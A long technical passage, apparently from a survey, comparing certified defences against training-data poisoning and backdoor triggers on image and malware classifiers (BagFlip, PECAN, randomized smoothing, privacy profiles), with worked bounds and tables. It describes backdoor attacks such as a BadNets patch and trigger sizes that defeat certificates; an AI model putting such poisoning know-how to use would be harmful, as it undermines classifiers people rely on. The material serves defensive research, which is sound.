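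MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, so they lose little when reduced to two levels. A CIFAR-10 photograph with two levels per colour channel would have only eight colours. Using two levels instead of four would lower the vote share CIFAR-10 needs at ρ = 0.9 from 0.9815 to 0.9444, the same as MNIST, but the models would have even less information for telling the classes apart. Some of the difference between the two datasets in the earlier table therefore comes from the number of levels used for each.

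### Larger triggers

All these requirements are for a one-feature trigger. On MNIST at ρ = 0.8, even a three-pixel trigger is too large to certify. With a four-pixel trigger, such as a 2 × 2 square, the chance that all four pixels show the attacker's values is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 with the trigger and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 without it. The attacker needs half of the votes, and the remaining 0.0904 comes from outcomes in which exactly three pixels show the attacker's values. Those outcomes are 16 times as likely with the trigger as without it, so they account for another 0.0904/16 = 0.00565 of the votes on the original image. The votes against the winner on that image must therefore stay below 0.0016 + 0.00565 = 0.00725, and the required vote share is about 0.9927.

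This value is above the ceiling of 0.9817, so BagFlip fails here in the same way as on CIFAR-10. A certificate at R = 0 would require 2,532 models that all predict the same label.

On CIFAR-10, even a one-pixel trigger can be too large to certify, because it may change all three of the pixel's colour values. The table gives the requirements at R = 0 for four-level colours.

| Changed colour values in the test photograph | Vote share required, ρ = 0.9 | Unanimous models, ρ = 0.9 | Vote share required, ρ = 0.7 | Unanimous models, ρ = 0.7 |
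|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9815 | 986 | 0.929 | 249 |
| 2 | 0.9993 | about 27,000 | 0.989 | about 1,600 |
| 3 (one whole pixel) | 0.99997 | about 725,000 | 0.996 | about 4,400 |

At ρ = 0.9, each extra colour value the attacker changes multiplies the number of models needed by 27. It also makes the least favourable outcome more likely, relative to the original image, by the same factor. The number of models grows more slowly at ρ = 0.7, but 1,000 are still too few for a second changed value. The 41.0% for aeroplanes and birds therefore covers an attacker who can make one pixel more or less red, but not one who can choose the pixel's colour.

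### EMBER, the second failure

BagFlip also fails against backdoors on EMBER, the larger malware dataset. Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.95 and binary features, such as whether a program has a certain property. The formula gives a required vote share of 0.974. EMBER has 200,000 test programs and two classes, so the error rate per estimate is even smaller than on CIFAR-10 and the vote ceiling is 0.9804. The requirement is only slightly below this ceiling, so at least 998 of the 1,000 models have to agree.

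Unlike on CIFAR-10, a certificate is mathematically possible here, but only against very small amounts of poisoning. If all 1,000 models agree, BagFlip can certify a prediction against about 32 poisoned programs, or 0.005% of the training set. The published plot of certified accuracy extends only to about 0.004%, or 24 programs. Without a trigger, BagFlip at the same ρ certified 57.4% of the test programs against 1,200 poisoned training programs (R = 0.20%), each with one changed feature.

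Part of this difference comes from bag size, which was 300 programs in the trigger-less experiment and 3,000 in the backdoor experiment. With bags of 300, a unanimous vote would certify a prediction against about 320 poisoned programs despite the trigger, ten times as many as with bags of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they used larger bags, but models trained on 300 noisy programs probably disagreed too often about noisy test programs to reach the 998 votes.

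Noise in the test program may do more harm here than noise in the training data. In the trigger-less experiment, where the test programs stay clean, changing 10% of the training features instead of 5% lowered ordinary accuracy only from 79.2% to 78.2%. Yet the PECAN paper reports that EMBER tolerates no more than 5% under BagFlip. One explanation is that a malware detector relies on a few informative features, and losing one in the program being classified matters more than losing it in some of the training examples.

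In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested defences against an actual backdoor attack on EMBER, but they left out BagFlip because its certified accuracy on the dataset was so low. The attacker had modified 600 training programs (0.1%), almost twenty times as many as BagFlip could have certified against with a unanimous vote, and used a trigger with up to three features instead of one.

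## Whether image dimension is the cause

Image size matters only indirectly to BagFlip's failure on CIFAR-10, and most of the evidence points to the small amount of data that each model learns from. Zhang and colleagues call the certificates of FeatFlip and RAB "practically ineffective due to the curse of dimensionality", the tendency of some guarantees to weaken as inputs get more features. The same explanation seems to fit BagFlip, since a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features and an MNIST digit has 784. But the theorems about this curse concern other kinds of attack, and the formulas that set BagFlip's radius do not include the number of features.

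### What the theorems cover

The theorems measure an attacker's change δ to an input with d features by its p-norm, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). The 1-norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the 2-norm, which RAB uses, is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest changes count for more, and in the limit the ∞-norm is the size of the largest change. BagFlip and FeatFlip use the 0-norm, which is the number of changed features, regardless of how much each one changed.

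Zhang and colleagues cite *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which proves that for ℓp norms with p above 2, the largest radius smoothing can certify falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. The proof covers a broad class of smoothing noise, drawn independently and from the same distribution for each feature. The theorem provides little information for p below 2.

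Under the ∞-norm, the loss arises because an attacker who may change every feature by ε can make a change of Euclidean length √d·ε. Each feature moves only slightly, but a detector given the pattern can add up the evidence from all d features, just as RAB's worst-case detector adds up evidence from r poisoned images. The noise on each feature therefore has to grow with √d to hide the change.

The next table applies the rate to three datasets, taking ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 features.

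| Norm | Rate at which the bound falls | MNIST to CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | does not fall | no change | no change |
| 4 | 1/d^(1/4) | divided by 1.4 | divided by 2.6 |
| ∞ | 1/d^(1/2) | divided by 2.0 | divided by 7 |

Even in the worst row, going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 only halves the bound, whereas BagFlip's backdoor radius for a unanimous vote drops from about 980 images to zero.

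Two other groups reached similar results in the same month. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much noise a guarantee requires. Suppose the attacker may change every colour value by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and the defender wants a guarantee whenever the winning class leads by more than half of the votes. The noise must then be at least 22 steps per value on CIFAR-10 and 155 on ImageNet, where it would obscure most of the photograph. The paper also finds that the noise requirement changes at p = 2 when the attack is measured in the p-norm. Below that, the noise per feature can stay constant however large the image is, and the paper cites earlier work that certified 0-norm robustness with discrete noise. BagFlip's proof borrows its counting formula from that work.

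*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general limit on the certified radius. It holds for any noise distribution, even one that varies from input to input, as long as the certificate uses only the vote shares. For norms above 2, the limit falls as the image dimension d grows, but for the 1-norm and the 2-norm it is constant. A footnote excludes the 0-norm attacker from the framework. None of these theorems therefore applies to a certificate that counts changed pixels, and for RAB's 2-norm they predict no loss from larger images.

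### A dimension limit for the 2-norm

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, seem to contradict this. For any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, they derived upper limits on the 2-norm radius that contain a factor of 1/√d. On real data, they found only a small gap between these limits and the radii that smoothing certified.

The factor is real, but it multiplies a quantity that usually grows with d. In the version that Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use, the limit is

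radius < (5/√d) · q,

where q is the distance from zero within which a share p* of the noise falls, apart from a tiny correction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d features has a total length close to σ√d, so the two square roots cancel. At a vote share of 0.999, the limit works out at 5.2σ for CIFAR-10 and 5.0σ for ImageNet. The radius that Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies at this vote share is 3.1σ for both.

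The limit on the certified radius falls if the defender has to reduce σ for larger images. Xia and colleagues plot a steep decline with dimension, but their curve sets σ = 1/√d, so the noise on each pixel shrinks as the image grows. Whether the curse of dimensionality affects the 2-norm therefore depends on how much noise per pixel a classifier can tolerate at each image size.

Larger images should let a classifier tolerate more noise. If a photograph is enlarged to twice its width and height by repeating every pixel, the classifier can average each block of four pixels. This restores the original photograph and halves the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise added to the enlarged one. The defender can therefore double σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, without losing accuracy, which doubles the certified radius.

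### BagFlip's formula without d

RAB's Gaussian bound depends on the noise, the votes, the trigger's norm and the number of poisoned images, but not on how many pixels each image has. The same is true of BagFlip's approximate formula for trigger-less attacks, which Zhang and colleagues prove as Theorem D.1:

r < (n/k) · ln(1 / (4p*(1 − p*))) / (2s · (ρ − γ) · ln(ρ/γ)).

The proof measures how different clean and poisoned runs look with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With two classes, the prediction holds if this divergence is less than ½·ln(1 / (4p*(1 − p*))). A bag consists of k independent draws, each of which picks a corrupted image with probability r/n, so the divergence is at most

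k · (r/n) · ln(ρ/γ) · T.

Here T is the average number of features in which a noisy copy of a corrupted image differs from the clean version, minus the average number in which it differs from the corrupted one. For each feature the attacker changed, the copy shows the attacker's value with probability ρ, which adds 1, and the original value with probability γ, which subtracts 1. Any other value differs from both versions and adds nothing. The features the attacker left alone cancel out, however many there are. So T = (ρ − γ)s, where s is the number of features changed, and T does not depend on the image dimension d.

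The next table gives the formula's values for one changed feature and ρ = 0.9, rounded down to whole images. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Setting | n/k | Levels per feature | Radius at p* = 0.9 | Radius at p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 100 | 600 | 2 | 174 images | 6 images |
| CIFAR-10, k = 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 8 images | none |
| CIFAR-10 with two levels | 50 | 2 | 14 images | none |
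| CIFAR-10 with bags of 83 | about 600 | 4 | 107 images | 4 images |

Before rounding, the MNIST radius at p* = 0.9 is 19.5 times the CIFAR-10 radius. A factor of 12 comes from n/k, the ratio of training set size to bag size, because CIFAR-10 models need larger bags and CIFAR-10's training set is slightly smaller. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from using four levels per colour value instead of two.

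The formula is loose, so its absolute values are too pessimistic. With the same bags on CIFAR-10, the bagging formula of Jia and colleagues certifies 25 images at p* = 0.9 and five at p* = 0.6. The exact BagFlip calculation can't do worse than bagging at the same vote share. Neither that calculation nor the vote share of 1 − γ/(2ρ) that a one-feature trigger requires depends on d.

The number of features, d, affects how long BagFlip's calculation takes but not the radii in its lookup table. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to d³ + k²d², so the table is slower to prepare for larger images.

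### The number of training images as a dimension

On one reading, Zhang and colleagues are right about RAB. RAB treats the whole training set as one large image, and its attacker can add a trigger of limited norm to many of the training images. This resembles an ∞-norm attacker who makes a small change to every pixel, with each training image playing the role of a pixel. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the n training images, the combined norm of the triggers grows as √n, so the largest trigger that RAB can certify shrinks as 1/√n.

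This explains why RAB is weak on any large training set, but not why it would be weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Poisoning 1% of the images gives a combined norm of 24.5 times the norm of a single trigger on MNIST and 22.4 times on CIFAR-10, which has fewer training images. BagFlip avoids most of the problem by training each model on a small bag of training examples.

### Where image size comes in

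A trigger of fixed appearance covers more features in a larger image. In the enlarged photograph, a mark that covered one pixel now covers four. BagFlip's approximate radius is inversely proportional to s, so it falls to a quarter, and the vote share that a backdoor certificate requires rises much closer to 1. This is effectively a curse of dimensionality for triggers that cover a constant share of the image. It doesn't affect BagFlip's published results on CIFAR-10, though, because the trigger in that experiment is a single feature, as on MNIST.

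Converting a 2-norm radius into a limit on each colour value also gives a weaker guarantee for larger images. A radius of 0.5 protects against changing every colour value by about 2.3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, but only a third of a step on ImageNet. RAB's alternative proof for uniform noise has a similar weakness. Its bound multiplies one factor for every changed feature, so it depends on how the trigger is spread out. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 and a trigger of norm 0.1, the product is 0.86 if the trigger changes one colour value, but 0.0003 if the same norm is spread evenly over all 3,072 values. A certificate needs a product above 0.5 even with a perfect vote, so the evenly spread trigger couldn't be certified for even one poisoned image. With Gaussian noise, the bound is the same for both triggers.

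The noise that hides a trigger also obscures the object in the photograph, and this conflict accounts for much of the shrinkage in certified radii on CIFAR-10. The number of pixels doesn't cause the conflict. At a given amount of noise per pixel, a truck is easier to recognise in a large photograph than in a small one, while a one-feature trigger is equally well hidden in both.

### Four datasets in order of size

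BagFlip's backdoor results get worse roughly as the number of features rises, from Contagio and MNIST to EMBER and CIFAR-10. But the datasets also differ in their number of examples and in how much noise their models tolerate. The table puts them on one scale by expressing the largest radius for a unanimous vote as r·k/n, the number of corrupted examples in an average bag. The last column repeats the calculation for every dataset with the same noise and two levels per feature.

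| Dataset | Features | Levels | ρ used | Corrupted examples per bag, as run | Same limit at ρ = 0.9 with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 135 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| EMBER | 2,351 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4 | not stated | 0 or no certificate | 0.62 |

With equal settings, the limits are nearly the same across datasets. The small differences come from test set size and number of classes, which affect the vote ceiling. In the experiments as run, MNIST does better than Contagio, despite having almost six times as many features, because its models tolerate twice as much noise.

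These limits assume that all 1,000 models agree, which is hard to achieve on CIFAR-10. The experiment on aeroplanes and birds counts against the idea that models disagree more because the inputs have more features. Those photographs have the same 3,072 features as the rest of CIFAR-10, and BagFlip certified 41.0% of them at R = 0. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the effect of dimension directly, which would mean running BagFlip on the same photographs at several resolutions with the bag size, colour levels and trigger size held constant.

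### Adding noise only to the test image

Evasion certificates are a cleaner comparison because the photographs are the same size but the models are trained on the full dataset. BagFlip's backdoor attack at R = 0 is also an evasion attack, one that changes a single colour value.

A change to one colour value has a 1-norm of at most 1, a change to two values has at most 2, and so on. Certificates for the 1-norm therefore cover these triggers. Yang and colleagues computed such certificates with uniform noise and 100,000 votes per photograph. They trained some of their networks to give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies of the same image, a technique called stability training. Those networks achieved the following certified accuracies:

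| Colour values the attacker may change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 47% | 48% |
| 3 (one whole pixel) | 39% | 43% |
| 4 | 28% | 39% |

BagFlip certifies none of the CIFAR-10 photographs against the attack in the first row. The image dimension is the same, so it can't explain the difference. ImageNet has 49 times as many features per photograph as CIFAR-10, and 1,000 classes instead of ten, yet its certified accuracies are similar, and higher from the second row down.

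The next results use Gaussian noise and the 2-norm. Some also use denoised smoothing, in which the defender runs each noisy copy through a separate denoising network before classifying it. The certificate remains valid because the proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single classifier. Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing in 2020 so that defenders could protect existing classifiers. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so a pretrained one already removes noise well.

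Xia and colleagues reran the diffusion method with a 50-million-parameter model for CIFAR-10 and a 552-million-parameter model for ImageNet. They also tested their own method, dual randomized smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy by 2-norm radius, using the better of two noise levels at each radius. The dual method's results are for the variant with σ of 0.25 and 0.5, the same levels as for ordinary smoothing.

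| Dataset and method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training on noisy images | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | 83.3% | 57.8% | 31.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser and dual smoothing | 85.6% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, training on noisy images | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser | 66.8% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 0% |
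| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser and dual smoothing | 65.4% | 52.0% | 41.0% | 24.4% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 500 photographs, and Xia and colleagues used a fairly small classifier, a ResNet-50. A stronger classifier would probably do better. Even so, ordinary smoothing without a denoiser certified more photographs on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 or more.

The zeros at a radius of 2.0 come from the number of votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, which is 1.91 at σ = 0.5, so no classifier could have reached 2.0 in those rows.

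### Noise and training data

A radius of 1.0 in the 2-norm covers any change to one colour value, so ordinary smoothing with a denoiser protects 31.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs from a one-feature trigger. This takes more noise than BagFlip uses. Gaussian noise would need σ = 0.48 to require a vote share of 0.9815, the same as BagFlip at ρ = 0.9. BagFlip changes only a tenth of the colour values, and its root-mean-square noise is between 0.15 and 0.23.

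A CIFAR-10 classifier can still be fairly accurate under noise of that strength if it has enough training data. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on noisy copies of the full training set classified 76.2% of the photographs correctly by majority vote at σ = 0.25, and 66.4% at σ = 0.5. The comparison with BagFlip is rough because Gaussian noise and random flips aren't equally harmful at the same strength. But the more important difference seems to be that BagFlip's models train on 1,000 noisy photographs instead of 50,000.

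The number of votes also explains part of the gap. With 1,000 votes, Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 could certify a radius of at most 1.23, so only photographs with a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote would keep their certificates at a radius of 1.0.

A denoiser might help BagFlip's models agree, but it would need protection from poisoning too. For CIFAR-10, Xia and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images. This is harmless in an evasion attack, where the training data are clean, but a backdoor attacker could have corrupted those images. The certificate would therefore hold only if the denoiser were trained on data that the attacker couldn't change.

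### Attempts to beat the dimension limit

Dual randomized smoothing splits each image into two smaller sub-images. One sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block, and the other takes the remaining two. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that both sub-images still show the object. The defender adds noise to each, classifies them separately and averages the vote shares.

To change the result, an attacker must alter the two sub-images by amounts whose norms add up to at least R₁ + R₂, the sum of the two certified radii. The total norm is smallest when the change is split equally, and by Pythagoras it is then (R₁ + R₂)/√2. If both sub-images have the same radius, the whole photograph's radius is √2 times as large. This raises the limit for unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 from 1.91 to 2.69, which makes the certificates at radius 2.0 possible.

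Xia and colleagues say their method slows the decline with dimension, since their limit is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n for sub-images with m and n features. With equal halves, that sum is 2.83/√d, so the limit still declines as 1/√d and only the constant improves. The practical gains are still substantial. At a radius of 0.5, the method improves on denoised smoothing by 10.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 7.2 on ImageNet with lower noise.

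Other attempts use more information than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues had identified this as a way around their limit, and they mention an earlier algorithm that used additional statistics about the classifier but ran 100 times slower. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the vote share under a second noise distribution. The worst-case classifier must then match both measurements, which rules out some of the classifiers that make the ordinary certificate weak. Against evasion attacks, the second measurement takes another round of passes through a finished network, but in a poisoning defence with noisy training data it would generally mean training a second ensemble.

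## Certifying the training data and the test image separately: PECAN and the composed certificate of 2026

BagFlip uses a single number for each test image, the share of models that vote for the winning class, to certify the prediction against poisoned training images and a trigger at the same time.

Two later methods handle the poisoned training data and the trigger in the test image separately. Both train each network on its own part of the training set, as in DPA, so that a poisoned image reaches few of them. They then use an evasion certificate to handle the trigger. Both certify some CIFAR-10 photographs against backdoor attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' BagFlip certified none.

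### How PECAN counts the votes

In PECAN, the defender partitions the training set and trains the networks as in DPA. Each network then labels the test image, and a verifier tries to prove that no allowed trigger can change that label. If the proof fails, the network abstains.

Let N₁ be the number of networks with a verified vote for the winning class, N₂ the number with a verified vote for the runner-up, and N₃ the number that abstain. An attacker who inserts or deletes r training images changes at most r partitions. In the worst case, the r networks trained on those partitions all had verified votes for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. The attacker may also use the trigger to make every abstaining network vote for the runner-up. The other networks were trained on clean data, and the trigger provably cannot change their votes.

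The winner therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the runner-up gets at most N₂ + r + N₃. Solving for r gives

radius = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is the same tie-breaking term as in DPA's formula. If the number inside the brackets is negative, the prediction has no certificate.

Suppose 70 of 100 networks vote for "truck", 15 vote for "bird" and the rest vote for other classes, with ties going to "truck". The table shows what happens as the verifier fails on more networks.

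| Unverified networks (N₃) | Verified "truck" votes (N₁) | Verified "bird" votes (N₂) | N₁ − N₂ − N₃ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no trigger allowed | 70 | 15 | 55 | 27 changes |
| 12 | 62 | 14 | 36 | 18 changes |
| 43 | 40 | 10 | −13 | no certificate |

In the second row, the verifier fails on eight networks that voted "truck", one that voted "bird" and three that chose other classes. Each lost "truck" vote lowers the radius by one, the same as a poisoned partition, because it moves from the winner's count to the runner-up's. Each lost vote for a third class lowers the radius by one half. The lost "bird" vote doesn't change the radius, since it already counted for the runner-up.

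As in DPA, a modified image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the 27 changes in the first row cover 13 modified images and the 18 in the second row cover nine.

With PECAN, a prediction with only 70% of the votes is safe from the trigger and has the same radius as in DPA, provided the verifier succeeds on all the networks. BagFlip needs a near-unanimous vote because its proof has to cover networks that depend on a single colour value. PECAN's verifier can rule out this dependence by analysing the network's weights.

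### How the verifier rules out a trigger

For the comparison with BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues used a verifier called CROWN-IBP. It calculates, layer by layer, how much a trigger could change the values inside a network.

Suppose a neuron multiplies one colour value by 0.5 and another by −0.2 and adds the results. If the two colour values are 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2. An attacker who can set one of them to anything between 0 and 1 can move the sum to any point between −0.1 and 0.4. The verifier calculates such a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and continues to the class scores. It verifies the vote if the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case.

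The calculation assumes that all the neurons can take their worst values at once, although a single trigger usually can't cause this. A network may therefore fail the check even if no trigger would make it misclassify the image. CROWN-IBP reduces the error by bounding the final scores with linear functions of the input, but some error remains and tends to build up with each layer.

An ordinary network's ranges are usually so wide that the check fails, so Zhang and colleagues trained the networks to pass it. On CIFAR-10, they trained each network on the ordinary objective for 25 epochs (passes through its data), spent the next 60 gradually replacing it with an objective based on the verifier's worst case, and used only that new objective for the last 215.

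PECAN's verification involves no random sampling, so it has no vote ceiling and no error rate to divide among test images. The defender can therefore certify any number of images with the same networks, whereas BagFlip's error rate covers a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train a new ensemble. Once the verifier has finished, computing PECAN's radius takes only a subtraction and a division, but BagFlip needs a lookup table that takes hours to prepare.

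### PECAN and BagFlip on CIFAR-10

The revised 2024 version of PECAN compares the two methods under these conditions:

| | PECAN | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the test image | one colour value | one colour value |
| Allowed change to a poisoned training image | anything, including its label | one colour value |
| Insertions and deletions | covered | not covered |
| Training images per network | about 1,000 or 500 (50 or 100 partitions) | 2,000 |
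| Network type | fully connected, four layers | fully connected, four layers |
| Ordinary accuracy | similar to BagFlip's | similar to PECAN's |
| Certified accuracy | higher at every poisoning amount | no meaningful certificates |

Zhang and colleagues present the results as curves, without percentages. They describe PECAN's advantage on CIFAR-10 as significant but list its small certified radii on this dataset among its limitations.

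PECAN's radii are small because the number of partitions limits them. With 50 networks, it can certify at most 25 insertions or deletions, or 12 modified images. With 100 networks, the limit is 50 insertions or deletions, or 25 modified images, which is 0.05% of the training set. PECAN can certify a nonzero radius even when the test image contains a trigger, but that radius can never exceed the one DPA certifies without a trigger for the same networks, because removing unverified votes can only narrow the vote gap.

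The network type also affects the comparison. PECAN used a fully connected network because CROWN-IBP works only with simple networks. A fully connected network treats a photograph as a list of numbers and has to learn which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks have this information built into their structure and usually recognise photographs much better.

On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 partitions certified more digits than BagFlip at every poisoning amount when both methods used fully connected networks. When BagFlip used its original convolutional networks, PECAN led only up to R = 0.63%, and BagFlip still certified some digits between 0.98% and 1.63%, where PECAN certified none.

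PECAN can also certify against triggers that change every pixel slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and allowed the attacker to change each colour value by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar to that for a one-feature trigger.

Training the CIFAR-10 networks took 0.6 hours on one graphics processor, whether there were 50 or 100 of them. Stronger networks would need a stronger verifier, which takes more computation. One such verifier took 42 minutes to check a single image with a hundred ResNets on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from many more classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharing intermediate results among the networks but leave this to future work. They also suggest replacing DPA's vote with Finite Aggregation or a run-off.

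### A 64-pixel patch on aeroplanes and birds

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against an actual backdoor. They used BadNets to add an 8 × 8 patch to 20 of the 10,000 training images of aeroplanes and birds, without changing the labels. The patch covers 192 colour values, far more than BagFlip can handle.

For this test, PECAN used PatchGuard++, a method for detecting patches, instead of CROWN-IBP. PatchGuard++ runs on BagNet, which is about as large as a ResNet-50 and classifies a photograph from small regions. It covers different parts of the photograph in turn and raises an alarm if the prediction changes with enough confidence. PECAN used 100 partitions. The defender gives no answer when the certified radius is smaller than the amount of poisoning.

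| Method | Attack success | Correct, with trigger | No answer, with trigger | Correct, clean images | No answer, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 4.5% | – | 89.7% | – |
| Friendly Noise | 16.7% | 83.3% | – | 86.0% | – |
| DPA | 6.2% | 24.6% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| PatchGuard++ alone | 1.6% | 0.3% | 98.1% | 77.2% | 18.3% |
| PECAN | 0.9% | 22.9% | 77.3% | 69.6% | 24.0% |

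Friendly Noise, a defence without a certificate, adds noise to the training images. It classified far more of the marked photographs correctly than PECAN did, but the attack succeeded against it about 19 times as often. PECAN's three figures for marked photographs add up to 101%, so at least one must be wrong.

PECAN cut the attack's success rate to 0.9%, from 6.2% with DPA, and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on clean photographs. Partitioning had already caused most of the drop in clean accuracy from 89.7%. Certifying an answer against all 20 poisoned images requires a radius of 40 changes. With two classes and 100 networks, at least 90 networks must cast usable votes for the same class to reach that radius.

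The 0.9% for the patch is weaker evidence than a certificate for all patches of that size, because it was measured against one known attack with a setting tuned for that attack. The setting is the alarm threshold in PatchGuard++. At a threshold of 1, PatchGuard++ never raises an alarm, and PECAN is identical to DPA. Zhang and colleagues used 0.99, which they chose to give the largest difference between accuracy and attack success.

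PECAN also gave no answer on 77% of the marked photographs. An attacker who can't force the label "bird" may settle for stopping the system from answering. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person or another system ready when PECAN gives no answer.

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP on EMBER, where the accuracy lost to the proof itself is easier to see. The attacker modified 0.1% of the training programs and used a three-feature trigger, which succeeded 67.2% of the time without a defence. PECAN with 3,000 partitions reduced this to 2.2%, compared with 33.9% for DPA and 6.6% for CROWN-IBP on a single network. But accuracy on clean programs fell from 98.4% to 42.4%. Most of that loss came from withheld answers, since accuracy was 89.2% when PECAN had to answer even without a certificate, though the attack then succeeded 25.5% of the time.

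### Privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) describes another way to separate the two halves of the attack. It measures how much protection randomness in training provides and how much random noise on the test image provides, then combines the two measurements.

The measurements come from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish results about a group without revealing any one person's record. A procedure is private if each output is almost as likely with that record as without it. The same property limits a poisoning attack, because corrupting one training image barely changes how likely each output is.

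The privacy profile measures this. For each positive number m, it gives δ(m), the largest amount by which an event's probability with clean data can exceed m times its probability with attacked data. The paper writes m as e^ε, the usual notation in differential privacy.

If the winning label has a vote share of p* with clean data, its share with attacked data is at least

(p* − δ(m)) / m.

This holds for every m, so the defender can use whichever value gives the highest bound. The four-outcome example from BagFlip, with a vote share of 0.95, gives these values:

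| m | δ(m) | Lower bound on the attacked vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The best bound is 0.80, the same as the knapsack argument gave. The two calculations always agree if the defender knows the full profile, so privacy profiles don't improve the worst-case bound, but they are easier to combine.

The knapsack argument requires the defender to sort all joint outcomes of training and test noise by their likelihood ratios. BagFlip does this for its bags and random flips with a special algorithm, but for many training procedures it isn't possible. With privacy profiles, the defender can analyse training and test noise separately. The two are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add. Software written for differential privacy can calculate the distribution of that sum numerically, even when the two parts use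 different kinds of randomness.

### Partitions with noise on the test image

The combined profile has a simple formula for DPA. Suppose the defender picks one of N partitions at random and uses the network trained on it to classify a noisy copy of the test image. A label's vote share is the probability that this procedure returns that label.

If the attacker has changed R partitions, the run uses one of them with probability R/N. The proof gives up on these runs completely, as it does in bagging. In the remaining runs, with probability 1 − R/N, the network is the same as before and only the trigger can change the result. If the test noise alone has the profile δ_b, the combined profile for m ≥ 1 is

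δ_c = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b.

With ten changed partitions out of 100 and δ_b = 0.30, this gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. Adding the two losses would give 0.40, because that double-counts runs with both a poisoned network and a harmful trigger.

For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a trigger of Euclidean norm u·σ, a two-class prediction is safe if

p* > R/N + (1 − R/N) · Φ(u + Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − R/N)))).

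The next table gives the required vote shares for N = 100, calculated from this formula.

| Changed training images (R) | No trigger | Trigger of norm σ/2 | Trigger of norm σ | Trigger of norm 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.925 | 0.992 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

Changing ten images raises the requirement from 0.50 to 0.60. A trigger as large as the noise raises it from 0.50 to 0.84, and the two together raise it to 0.89. With 40 changed images and the same trigger, it reaches 0.985, slightly above BagFlip's requirement at ρ = 0.9 for a one-feature trigger and clean data.

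With ten classes of photographs, a lower share of the votes can be enough if the rest are spread across the other classes. For example, with clean training data and a trigger of norm σ, 70% is enough if the runner-up gets only 5%.

Unlike DPA and PECAN, the paper counts a modified image as one change. This is correct only if the image stays in its partition. If ten modified images each move to a different partition, they alter 20 partitions, and the relevant row is R = 20.

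### Cheap votes and a pooled count

Votes take much less computation here than in BagFlip. Once the defender has trained the 100 networks, each extra vote needs only a new noisy copy of the test image and one pass through one network. The defender can therefore collect 100,000 votes per photograph, as Cohen and colleagues did for evasion. Even with an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the vote ceiling would then be 0.9998, and every vote share in the table could be proved.

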